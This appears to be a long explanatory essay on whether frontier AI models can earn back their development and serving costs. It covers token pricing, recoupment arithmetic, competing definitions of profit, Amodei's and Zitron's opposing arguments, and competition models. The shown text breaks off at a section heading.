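# Can Frontier AI Tools Earn Back Their Training and Running Costs from What Software Buyers Will Pay?

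## What a frontier model costs, and what it means to earn that back

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and sell access to software developers, businesses and the public. A company spends a very large sum before it has anything to sell, then pays for computing power every time a customer uses the product, an expense that makers of ordinary software hardly have. Executives, analysts and journalists disagree about whether customers will pay enough to cover both costs. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use "profitable" to mean different things.

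### Making a model, running it and charging for it

The unit of sale is the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The seller counts both the tokens a model takes in and the tokens it puts out. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that customers use up tokens as they buy them, so nobody can resell them the way people resell software licenses. Sellers are therefore fairly free to charge different customers different prices for the same model.

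*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the two stages of training that give a model its abilities. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices and receives rewards for good results, which teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a helpful assistant.

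The quoted cost of training a model usually covers only the final run, which produces the model that goes on sale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The same calculation gives about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins of error, but all three shares are well below half. A smaller final run also doesn't necessarily mean less computing overall. Epoch AI, the research group that published these estimates, thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 did, although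 its final run took less.

Development cost therefore has to include research, experiments, failed attempts, training runs and the staff behind them. The company spends all of this before the first sale, so later pricing decisions can't change the amount.

Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, or serving, and the cost of the computing it uses is the serving cost. This cost rises with use and with the speed customers want, since chips that handle many requests at once produce cheaper tokens but keep each customer waiting longer. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works out this trade-off between speed and cost per token, and notes that the total cost of running models has grown to match, and in some cases exceed, the initial cost of training them.

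Development and serving costs are connected through the size of the model. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) writes a developer's profit as revenue from tokens minus two computing bills. Training takes about 6 × n × d operations, where n is the size of the model and d the amount of training data. Inference takes about 2 × n × t, where t is the number of tokens sold. Since n appears in both, a company that builds a bigger model pays more to train it and then pays more to produce every token it ever sells. A bigger model has to command a higher price per token, or extra customers will not help much. (The formula leaves out staff and failed experiments, so it understates the development side.)

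Developers who call a model from their own software through an application programming interface (API) pay a metered price per million tokens, one of the two main ways customers pay. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. Recently processed input that the system has cached costs $0.20 per million tokens. A version of the service that runs up to two and a half times as fast costs twice as much.

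Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. An agent is a program in which the model works through many steps, reading files, running tests and editing code, and it rereads much of the same material at each step. If the job takes 200,000 tokens of fresh input, 2 million tokens of cached input and 30,000 tokens of output, it costs $1.60 plus $0.40 plus $1.20 at those rates, or $3.20. Without the cache discount, it would cost $18.80.

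The alternative is a flat-rate plan, a fixed monthly fee that includes an allowance of use. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a technology research firm, gives $20 a month for Anthropic's Pro plan and $100 or $200 for its Max plans. A Pro subscriber who runs thirty of those bug fixes in a month, if the allowance covers that many, pays $20 for use that would cost $96 at metered prices. If serving costs 40 cents per dollar of metered price, the seller spends about $38 on those jobs and loses about $18. Subscribers who rarely use the program offset some of that loss. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, put low-cost subscriptions among the most heavily subsidized AI products, though it gave no cost figures for the plans. Large companies often pay a fee per employee plus metered charges for use. According to Sacra, metered use as a whole brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue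 in the first nine months of 2026.

### The recoupment condition

A model earns back its development cost if the money left over from selling it, after paying to serve it, adds up to at least that cost before customers move on. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, a theoretical paper on automation in service firms, put this in one line: a supplier trains a model when its margin on each unit of use, multiplied by the use it expects over the model's life, covers the cost of training. Month by month, and with the whole development cost in place of training alone, the condition is:

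(p₁ − c₁) × q₁ + (p₂ − c₂) × q₂ + … + (pₙ − cₙ) × qₙ ≥ D

Here p is the average price of a million tokens in a given month, c is the cost of serving them, q is the number of millions sold, n is the model's selling life in months, and D is the development cost.

A hypothetical company spends $1 billion developing a model that brings in $200 million a month, and serving costs 40 cents of each dollar of revenue. That leaves $120 million a month, so the model repays its development cost in a little over eight months. If a better model replaces it after six months, it will have returned $720 million, which is $280 million short. To break even in six months, the company would need about $278 million of revenue a month at the same margin, or serving costs of about 17 cents on the dollar at the same revenue.

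A price cut can shrink the surplus by a much larger proportion than it shrinks revenue. If the price halves and nothing else changes, monthly revenue drops to $100 million while the serving bill stays at $80 million. The monthly surplus falls from $120 million to $20 million, and repayment takes fifty months. Customers would have to use six times as many tokens to restore the original surplus. If the serving cost per token halves along with the price, they would only have to use twice as many. A fall in token prices is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it came from cheaper serving.

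The selling life, n, is the term the company controls least. It ends when a better model arrives, from a rival or from the company itself. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out very fast, and put GPT-5's selling life at only four months.

### Four things people mean by "profitable"

If the same invented company sells the model for a full twelve months and spends $3 billion that year developing a successor, it can accurately be called profitable or unprofitable, depending on whether the spending on the successor is counted.

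| Test | What it compares | The invented company after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue covers serving | Revenue against serving cost | Pass: $2.4 billion against $960 million |
| The model repays its own development | Lifetime revenue minus serving cost, against that model's development cost | Pass: $1.44 billion against $1 billion |
| The company covers all current spending | The year's revenue against everything the company spends that year, including on the next model | Fail: $2.4 billion against $3.96 billion |
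| Investors earn a return | Cash that investors eventually get back, against what they put in and could have earned elsewhere | Undecided: they are $2.56 billion out of pocket |

A company that cannot cover its serving cost loses more money with every sale. Covering that cost is necessary to earn back the cost of training, but far from sufficient, since a company with only $1 left after paying for serving would meet this condition.

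A model can repay its own development cost while the company loses billions, as in the table, because each model costs more than the last. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic describe their businesses in roughly these terms. A company can also show a surplus before its model has repaid its development cost. If the invented company had stopped all research on the day its model went on sale, it would have shown a surplus of $120 million in the first month, with $880 million of development cost still outstanding. A company can improve its current accounts by not building the next model, but only until customers leave for a competitor that did build one.

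Investors need more than repayment, because someone who puts in $1 billion and gets $1 billion back eight months later has earned nothing for tying up the money. If the investors in the invented model want a return of 1% a month, repayment takes nearly nine months instead of a little over eight. The difference becomes serious when losses last for years. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing company Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over fourteen years before its first profitable year, 2023. Uber covered that year's spending, but its early backers still had to recover the earlier losses, through later profits or by selling their shares to people who expected those profits.

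Companies' published accounts do not exactly match any of these tests. They report two main margins. Gross margin is revenue minus "cost of revenue", as a share of revenue. For an AI company, cost of revenue is mostly serving cost. Operating margin also subtracts salaries, marketing, offices, lawyers and, in a full set of accounts, research and development.

The invented company has so far had no sales staff or lawyers, so this version adds overhead costs. Serving takes $80 million of its $200 million in monthly revenue, which leaves a serving margin of 60%. Customer support and payment processing take another $10 million, which leaves a gross margin of 55%. Sales, administration and the staff who keep the service running take $50 million, which leaves an operating margin before research of 30%. Research on the successor takes $250 million, which brings the operating margin to minus 95%.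 All four margins describe the same month, but the recoupment time depends on which one is used. Counting the support and overhead costs, the model needs almost seventeen months to repay $1 billion, twice as long as when only serving costs are counted.

Sevilla and colleagues argue that gross margin is the better guide for a company growing this fast, because marketing costs usually grow more slowly than sales. That seems reasonable for judging where a company is heading, but it is a weaker argument about whether a particular model has paid for itself, because the company still spent money on marketing while that model was on sale.

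Gross margins are also hard to compare. Companies give away a lot of use to attract customers, and an accountant can count the computing for free users as a cost of revenue, which lowers the gross margin, or as marketing, which does not. Payments to a partner that shares in the revenue raise the same problem. Sevilla and colleagues leave OpenAI's payments to Microsoft out of their gross margin, though they acknowledge that standard accounting would include them. Sacra warns that an outsider can't get a gross margin by dividing revenue by a company's total computing bill, because the bill includes computing for research. Finally, many companies publish an adjusted operating income that leaves out some costs, mainly pay in shares. This adjustment can turn an operating loss into a profit. Anthropic's operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 was 15% with the adjustment and minus 3% without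 it.

### Where the price settles

A sale benefits both sides at any price between the serving cost and the buyer's willingness to pay, which is the most the buyer would pay rather than go without. That range can be wide. Suppose a model does a job worth $100 to a software company and costs $6 to serve. If that model is the only way to do the job, any price between $6 and $100 leaves both better off.

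Now suppose a rival model does the same job slightly worse, so that the result is worth $90, at a price of $5. The software company can gain $85 by using the rival, so it will pay at most $15 for the better model, even though that model's work is still worth $100. If the rival then catches up in quality and keeps its price, the limit falls to $5. That is below the first company's serving cost, so it does better to let the customer go.

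Banerjee and Wang prove a version of this result. In their model, buyers choose the lowest price per unit of quality, and a generic service of quality one sells for a price of one. A firm whose service is one and a half times as good can charge at most one and a half, because it sells nothing at a higher price. Their firms are law offices and design studios competing against plain AI output, but a frontier developer competing against cheaper models is in much the same position. Real buyers disagree about quality, and switching models takes work, so a seller can usually charge somewhat more than this limit.

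Instead of a given frontier model, software buyers may use another one, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), an older model or an employee. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which is better. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, and concludes that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage with a model it did not keep improving. Sometimes the alternative comes from the same seller, as with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2 and which Anthropic recommends starting with for most everyday coding.

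*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates the full cost of serving, which includes a share of what the company paid for its chips, from the marginal cost, which leaves that share out. Once a company has its chips, it gains from any sale priced above marginal cost, so marginal cost sets the lower end of the range. Development cost does not affect this limit, because the company has already spent the money and cannot recover it by refusing a sale. Competition can therefore push the price too low for any seller to ever recoup development, even though each additional sale is still a sensible one to make.

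### One model, many products

A company can use the same model in many of the products it sells. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 for programming, financial analysis, scientific research and design, through its own applications and the API. Economists call the cost of developing such a model a joint cost because the company pays it once and no product causes any particular part of it.

Suppose the invented model's $120 million monthly surplus comes from a coding tool ($70 million), a chat assistant ($30 million), other companies' software ($15 million) and a bug-finding tool ($5 million). On its own, the bug-finding tool would need more than sixteen years to repay $1 billion. It is still worth selling as long as it brings in more than it costs to serve and to maintain as a separate product, because whatever is left helps repay the $1 billion. The products have to repay that sum together. If each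 covered only its own costs, each would look sound, but none of the $1 billion would ever be repaid.

Generations of models also share development costs, which makes it hard to say whether a given model has repaid its own. Sevilla and colleagues found no clean way to decide whether GPT-5's cost should include failed experiments or work on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and some of what OpenAI learned will presumably go into GPT-6. How these costs are divided can change whether a model counts as having repaid its share. In the invented example, the model that customers abandoned after six months fell $280 million short of its $1 billion cost. If half of that cost is assigned to the successor because it uses the same research, the first model repaid its share in a little over four months. The company has the same amount of money either way, but the successor starts with an extra $500 million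 to recover.

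## The view that each model already pays for itself

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent years losing money. Their chief executives blame the cost of building the next model and say that selling existing ones is a sound business. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the argument most fully, with numbers that readers can check.

### Amodei's arithmetic

In a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Amodei imagined a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023. The model earns $200 million in 2024, while the company spends $1 billion on a successor. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on a third model. He said the figures were not exact and were not Anthropic's.

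Counted by calendar year, the company does worse and worse:

| Year | Revenue | Training spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Counted by model, it doubles its money each time:

| Model | Training cost | Revenue the next year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
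| 2023 model | $100 million | $200 million | +$100 million |
| 2024 model | $1 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| 2025 model | $10 billion | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Both tables cover the same payments, and in both the company has paid out $8.9 billion more than it has taken in by the end of 2025. Amodei concluded that "every model is profitable" although the company loses money every year. He compared each model to a separate venture. He also took the rising spending as a sign that the business would be larger the following year, though it shows only that the company expects this.

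Amodei left serving costs out of this version but included them in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said, "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." He described a model that costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. In the year the model brings in that revenue, the company loses $7 billion because it also spends $10 billion on the next one.

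Whether the model pays for itself depends largely on what the $1 billion includes. If it covers only the final training run, and final runs account for about a tenth of spending on research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the full cost is $10 billion and the model loses $7 billion. Amodei probably meant something broader, since he used "training" and "research" almost interchangeably in that interview. He treats salaries and buildings as a separate, fairly small expense.

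Sam Altman of OpenAI has made the more modest claim that revenue covers serving and the other running costs, not that any model has repaid its development. According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he told reporters in August 2025, "We're profitable on inference," and said that without training costs OpenAI would be "a very profitable company". Even this may have been slightly generous. A forum user, 827a, quoted a podcast account of Altman making a similar claim in front of Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who answered that they were "pretty close". A forum post quoting a podcast is weak evidence, but nobody at OpenAI had published figures that would settle the matter.

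### What the price of open-weight models suggests

Outsiders can't see what it costs Anthropic or OpenAI to serve a model, but they can see what other companies charge to serve open-weight models. A host that downloads one has no development cost to recover. Other hosts can sell the same model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. If hosts profit at a low price, serving must cost less than that price.

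Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks almost anyone can earn more from selling access to a model than the computing costs. In an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he gave the steps: get a rack of Nvidia chips, download the Chinese model Kimi, install freely available serving software, and offer the result on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

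Suppose hosts charge $3 per million output tokens for an open-weight model, and a frontier developer charges $25 for a model of the same size. If the hosts are not losing money, the developer's serving cost is probably no more than $3, which leaves it at least $22.

The weak point is the assumption that the models are "of the same size". Amodei himself said in the 2025 interview that larger models cost more to run, whatever design the developer uses. If the frontier model were ten times as large and cost ten times as much to serve, the $25 price would lose money. Hosting prices therefore show that a fairly good model is cheap to serve, but they are weaker evidence about the biggest models, whose sizes the leading American developers don't publish.

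The hosts' finances partly support this view and partly weaken it. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes hosts that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it. Their costs include the cloud company's profit, so a developer with cheaper access to chips could serve the same model for less. But investors are also putting a lot of money into these hosts. *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference* (Dina, 2026) reports one such funding round, and a host with $1.5 billion in new capital can afford to sell below cost for some time to win customers.

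An average cost per token can also mislead. MBI Deep Dives' *The Fat-Tailed Economics of AI* draws on essays by Anjali Shrivastava to explain why. The longer a conversation gets, the more computing and memory each new word takes, and when many long jobs arrive together, the servers slow down for everyone. On a flat-rate plan, a few heavy users can wipe out much of the gross profit from the rest. In a 2025 interview with Amodei, Alex Kantrowitz mentioned a developer who got $6,000 worth of use at API prices from a $200 monthly subscription. At the 75% serving margin in Amodei's later example, that customer would cost $1,500 a month to serve. Amodei replied to Kantrowitz that Anthropic was not losing money and had just tightened the limits.

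### What a megawatt earns

Dylan Patel's other evidence, which doesn't depend on the size of the model, compares what a megawatt of chips costs in a year with the revenue it generates. The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws. He puts the cost at $10 million to $15 million, a range that Amodei also gave for the industry, and says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At those figures the serving margin is between 70% and 80%. He contrasts this with GPT-4, which he says OpenAI served at a loss on an older generation of chips.

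The $50 million applies to megawatts that are serving customers. Dylan Patel estimates that a frontier developer uses only about 40% of its computing for this, and the rest goes to research and training. Each serving megawatt therefore has to cover its own cost and that of another one and a half megawatts. At $13 million per megawatt, that comes to $32.5 million, not including staff. Revenue of $50 million covers this easily, but $30 million, the bottom of the range for current revenue that Patel gave elsewhere in the interview, falls a little short.

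Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-listing documents, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic started 2026 with just under two gigawatts of computing capacity (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts) and will end it with more than five. An average of three and a half gigawatts gives revenue of $19 million per megawatt across all uses. If 40% of that capacity serves customers, it earns about $48 million per megawatt. The average capacity is a guess, but the result is close to Patel's figure, and it suggests that revenue now exceeds the cost of all the computing, including research.

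Computing costs are rising, though. Dylan Patel says SpaceX has sold capacity at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt to buyers including Anthropic and Google. He expects most computing to stay below $20 million per megawatt, because builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow. If a developer paid $25 million per megawatt for all of its capacity, each megawatt used for serving would have to earn $62.5 million just to cover the computing.

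### What has to stay true

All of these calculations depend on the margin surviving competition. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host and no relation to Dylan, told Amodei that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so it must stay ahead to earn anything. Amodei answered that competition among three or four suppliers does not drive margins to zero. He pointed to cloud computing, where the services differ less than AI models do. In 2025 he had predicted that the price of a given level of ability would fall, while the price of the best available model would stay about the same.

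Amodei invoked the Cournot model, in which each of a few firms decides how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the market price. In its simplest form, the margin is 1 ÷ (n × e), where n is the number of equal-sized firms and e is the percentage by which use rises when the price drops 1%. With three firms and e equal to 1, the margin is 33%. Amodei's example uses a 75% margin, which would require customers to respond less than half as strongly to price. On the same $4 billion of revenue, a 33% margin leaves $1.3 billion after serving costs, so the model would still repay its $1 billion, with little left over. Real models are not interchangeable, which should raise the margin. Dylan Patel adds that customers currently keep most of the value that models create, so some would presumably pay more. He also expects revenue per megawatt to stall if safety rules keep developers from releasing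 their best models.

Amodei's example also gives each model a full year on sale. A surplus of $3 billion over twelve months is $250 million a month, which would repay the model's $1 billion cost in four months, the selling life that Sevilla and colleagues gave GPT-5. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a company that stopped training would make a profit for only about two months before it lost its lead. In two months, the model in Amodei's example would repay half its cost.

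For the whole company to make money, spending on successor models has to grow more slowly. In Amodei's later example, the model earns $3 billion after the cost of serving it to customers, so the company breaks even if the next model costs $3 billion and loses money if it costs more. If the next model costs $1 billion, as the current one did, the company makes $2 billion a year. Amodei expects something like this eventually, because computing is growing threefold a year and the economy can't grow nearly that fast.

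He gave a second example with the budget levelled off. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on training and half on serving, and the serving half supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. In general, if serving takes a share s of the computing budget K and the serving margin is m, revenue is sK ÷ (1 − m). Revenue exceeds K whenever the share spent on training, 1 − s, is smaller than m. Here training takes 50% and the margin is 67%, so revenue could be a third lower, at $100 billion, before the company lost money on computing.

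Companies might not hold training at half, however. Dwarkesh Patel asked why a company that believed in rapid progress wouldn't spend more. Amodei replied that returns diminish, because raising the share from 50% to 70% buys a model only 1.4 times as large, and the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. That is a reasonable answer for a single company, but he also said that competition between companies would push research budgets up.

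Altman and Dylan Patel disagree about whether serving or research will take a growing share of computing. In a December 2025 interview covered in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability*, Altman said that serving would use more and more of OpenAI's computing until it "subsumes the training expense". Dylan Patel thinks research's share is already rising and will keep rising, because he expects better models to be worth more than current sales. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, likewise expect Anthropic to put its margins into new models. If they are right, AI companies could earn high revenue per megawatt for years without making much profit.

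Amodei also argues that AI companies profit when demand exceeds their forecasts and lose money when it falls short, because they order computing a year or two ahead. On that view, Anthropic's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, $3.9 billion according to Mowshowitz, may partly mean that it had too little computing left for research.

### When one generation disappoints

The 2025 model in Amodei's first example cost $10 billion and must earn $20 billion in 2026 for the pattern to hold. The two earlier models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion.

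| Revenue of the 2025 model | Result for that model | Result for all three models |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | +$10 billion | +$11.1 billion |
| $10 billion | $0 | +$1.1 billion |
| $5 billion | −$5 billion | −$3.9 billion |
| $2 billion | −$8 billion | −$6.9 billion |

In the third row, revenue is two and a half times the previous year's, yet the loss is more than three times all the company's earlier profits combined. Like Amodei's, these figures leave out serving costs, and they also leave out any spending on a fourth model. If the company had kept to the pattern and spent $100 billion on a successor in 2026, it would have lost $95 billion that year.

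This happens because each model costs ten times as much as the one before, so all the earlier models together cost about a ninth as much as the newest. Even if each of them earned twice its cost, their combined profits would cover only a ninth of the newest model's cost. The newest model would have to earn back about 89% of its cost for the company to break even. If costs tripled each time instead, earlier profits would cover half. A record of profitable models therefore gives little protection against a loss on the next one while spending grows this fast.

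Amodei conceded much of this in 2025, when he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20% or 25%. If that happened, he said, the industry would have wasted one large round of spending and would go back to earning a profit on existing models. A model that nobody improves on can also sell for longer. If the $10 billion model brought in $5 billion a year and a quarter of that went on serving, it would repay its cost in two years and eight months.

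That calculation works only if prices hold for the whole period, even as cheaper models catch up. Kantrowitz raised this with Amodei, who called open-weight models "a red herring" because somebody still has to pay to run them. But the argument that models are cheap to serve relies partly on the low prices hosts charge to run open-weight models, and a frontier model that had stopped improving would have to compete with those prices.

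If revenue falls short because customers are slow to adopt AI, while rivals keep improving their models, the company doesn't get the extra years and still owes money for computing it ordered in advance. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing for 2027 and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, which is why it orders less than its growth rate would suggest.

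## The view that prices will not cover the costs

Amodei's arithmetic works only if customers pay well above the cost of serving them and rivals don't force prices down before development costs are repaid. Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant who writes a widely cited newsletter attacking the AI industry's finances, denies that customers pay enough. Other critics accept that the tools are valuable and affordable to run, but expect competition to pass the gains on to buyers. The two arguments are hard to combine, because Zitron says running AI keeps getting more expensive, while the other critics say it is getting cheaper so fast that no seller can keep a margin.

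### What Zitron claimed in 2025

In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* (September 2025), Zitron argued that OpenAI and Anthropic lost money on inference itself. He wrote that companies that built products on their models also lost money, and that users would never accept prices high enough to end these losses.

His evidence on costs was that reasoning models, which write out their steps at length before they answer, use far more tokens than older models. If the cost of a token halves but a job takes five times as many tokens, the job costs two and a half times as much to run. The arithmetic is correct, but customers who pay by the token cover the extra use, so the seller's margin need not shrink. Sellers who charge a fixed fee have to absorb the extra cost.

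Ed Zitron told a podcast in November that inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue, according to Garrison Lovely's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (Obsolete, 2026). Zitron had also obtained figures for OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud, which put inference at $5.02 billion for the first half of 2025, according to Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025). That was about twice the $2.5 billion in earlier press reports.

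### The leaked accounts and his later position

In June 2026 someone leaked OpenAI's audited accounts to Zitron, who published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In 2025 OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion and its revenue was $13.07 billion, a gross margin of 43%, as Lovely pointed out. Two or three times revenue would have been $26 billion to $39 billion, while OpenAI's total spending that year, including research, was $34 billion.

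Some readers of Obsolete objected that OpenAI might be recording the cost of free or discounted use as marketing. Lovely replied that, according to The Information, OpenAI counts free users' computing in cost of revenue, while Anthropic lists it separately. Even if all $5.73 billion of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending had gone to serving users, serving would have cost only about 1% more than revenue, which is too little to support Zitron's claim.

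The cloud figures are harder to explain. OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion of Microsoft's charges under cost of revenue for all of 2025. If $5.02 billion of that was for inference in the first six months, as Zitron's leak indicates, only $1.03 billion would remain for all the other charges that year. OpenAI may have recorded some of the inference as research, since researchers also run models to test them and to produce training data. In that case the leak could be accurate, but some of the inference would not have been for customers.

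Lovely thinks Zitron then changed his argument and began counting training as part of the cost of each sale. One of Lovely's readers explained this version well by comparing research to fruit that spoils, since it becomes worthless within months, when a rival or OpenAI itself releases something better. If a company must keep replacing its models to keep its customers, research is a running cost even though accountants list it separately.

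Lovely answered that a company with a positive margin can grow until it covers its research, provided that revenue grows faster than research spending. OpenAI met that condition in 2025, when its revenue grew about 3.5-fold and its research spending about 2.5-fold. But research still cost almost one and a half times revenue. If both kept growing at those rates and the gross margin stayed at 43%, gross profit would cover research after about three and a half years, when OpenAI would need revenue of around $1 trillion a year. If research spending stopped growing, revenue of $45 billion would cover it at the same margin.

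Zitron's criticism of Anthropic's first reported profit was better supported. In a May 2026 podcast episode, *Anthropic Is Not Profitable Unless You Remove Its Costs*, he said that the profit Anthropic expected for the second quarter depended on discounted computing from SpaceX and on a measure that leaves out some costs. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of press reports on the company's share-listing documents, gives an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year and a profit of $1.6 billion on the company's adjusted measure.

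By October 2026, Zitron was stressing in *Exit Liquidity* (2026) that buyers outside the technology industry had seen no financial benefit, and that Anthropic used a "stretched definition" of profitability and owed more than $430 billion under contracts it could not cancel. These claims could all be true even if every sale brings in more than it costs to serve, so the leaked accounts don't refute them.

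Zitron's forecasting record is a reason to check his numbers. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* found that almost all the forecasts it checked were wrong, including repeated predictions that models had stopped improving. In mid-2026, Zitron admitted that they had improved to a limited extent. Luu also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Luu started from a list of predictions that ChatGPT supplied, so the selection may not be representative. We also can't infer from bad forecasts about technology whether customers will keep paying.

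### Flat-rate plans and rising bills

In *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* (April 2026), Zitron gave more attention to subscriptions. He wrote that users could get $8 to $13.50 of tokens for each dollar they paid, so their habits and much of the enthusiasm for AI tools depended on a price that could not last. His main example was GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2023 Microsoft charged individuals $10 a month and lost more than $20 a month on the average user. In April 2026 GitHub announced that it would bill all Copilot customers for the tokens they used, because it could no longer absorb the cost of long coding sessions.

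At the 75% serving margin in Amodei's example, though, $8 of tokens at metered prices costs $2 to serve. A plan that allows $8 of tokens per subscription dollar therefore breaks even on a subscriber who uses half the allowance, and one that allows $13.50 breaks even at about 30%. Whether the plans lose money overall depends on how much of the allowance the average subscriber uses, which neither Zitron nor his critics know.

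A company that resells somebody else's model is in a worse position because it pays the metered price, so $8 of tokens costs it close to $8 unless it has negotiated a discount. The Information reported that Cursor, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's models, had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The margin has since turned positive, according to reports that Zitron doubts. One of Lovely's readers pointed out that when resellers spend investors' money on tokens and sell the results at a loss, developers will lose some of the demand for their frontier models if the investors stop paying.

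Zitron expects ordinary companies to cut back too, once they see metered bills. He estimated that a team of ten programmers would spend $75,600 a year on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, assuming each spent $30 per working day. According to Anthropic's documentation, nine out of ten users stay below $30 and the average is about $13, at which the team would spend about $32,800 a year. He also cited Uber, which spent its entire 2026 AI budget in a few months. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) found this unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well. Evans thinks inference clearly has a positive gross margin, but he also reports that many finance chiefs have been unpleasantly surprised by their bills.

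So far, customers have not stopped spending. Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $11.5 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from roughly 140% in the second quarter to less than 50% in the third. This could be the start of a pullback or the ordinary slowing of a much larger business.

Zitron bases the claim that buyers gain nothing on Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who finds that revenue per worker and profit margins are flat at the 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index outside the seven technology giants. This is weak evidence about whether the tools are worth their price. If a company with $10 billion of revenue spends $20 million on AI and saves $40 million, it doubles its money, but its profit margin rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Competition may also force companies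 to pass the savings on to their customers. Slok's averages can't show that AI pays off either, and a finance chief looking to cut costs might cut AI spending without waiting for better evidence.

### If the models are interchangeable

The other argument is that competition can push prices down to the cost of serving the models, even if customers are happy with them. In a simple example, two companies sell models that customers regard as identical. Each model costs $4 per million tokens to serve and sells for $10, and customers buy 100 trillion tokens a month, half from each company. Each company therefore has $300 million a month left after serving costs. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it takes the whole market and has $590 million left. The other can win everyone back at $9.80, and the price cuts continue until the price is barely above $4 and both companies have almost nothing left to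 repay development. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

Two sellers are enough to produce this result. The Cournot model that Amodei prefers leaves three sellers a healthy margin because they compete on quantity, not price. Real AI companies do some of both. They order computing capacity years ahead, which limits how much they can sell, and then choose their prices. If each company in the example could serve only 50 trillion tokens a month, neither would gain by cutting its price, because it could not serve the extra customers.

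The research firm SemiAnalysis relies on this point. According to the economist Brad DeLong's summary, it argues that chips and electricity will stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, so a company with a frontier model can base its price on what the work is worth to the customer. Companies can price this way only while the shortage lasts. If each could serve 80 trillion tokens, a price cut would win customers again.

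Cheaper serving doesn't help sellers of identical models. If the cost falls from $4 to 40 cents, competition pushes the price down too. David Crespo makes this point about coding tools, arguing that their makers never expected to keep charging $20 for something that had come to cost them $2. He compares them to shops selling televisions, which take a percentage on each sale and don't expect to keep the savings when televisions get cheaper. That percentage can support a shop, which did not pay to invent the television, but it is too thin to cover what a frontier developer spent on developing its model.

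Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who compares selling computing to running an airline. Both businesses have high fixed costs but spend little to serve each extra customer. Dubach reports that the world's airlines earned a net margin of 0.8% between 1945 and 2000. He thinks AI companies are worse placed than airlines, because a customer can change models by editing two lines of code.

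A company that expected competition to push its price down to cost would not spend $1 billion on a model identical to one already on sale. But some companies have other reasons to build one. Dubach argues that Meta gave away its models to keep other companies from controlling the technology its social networks depend on. A frontier developer can therefore face a rival that doesn't need to earn back its development cost by selling the model.

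### If one model is better

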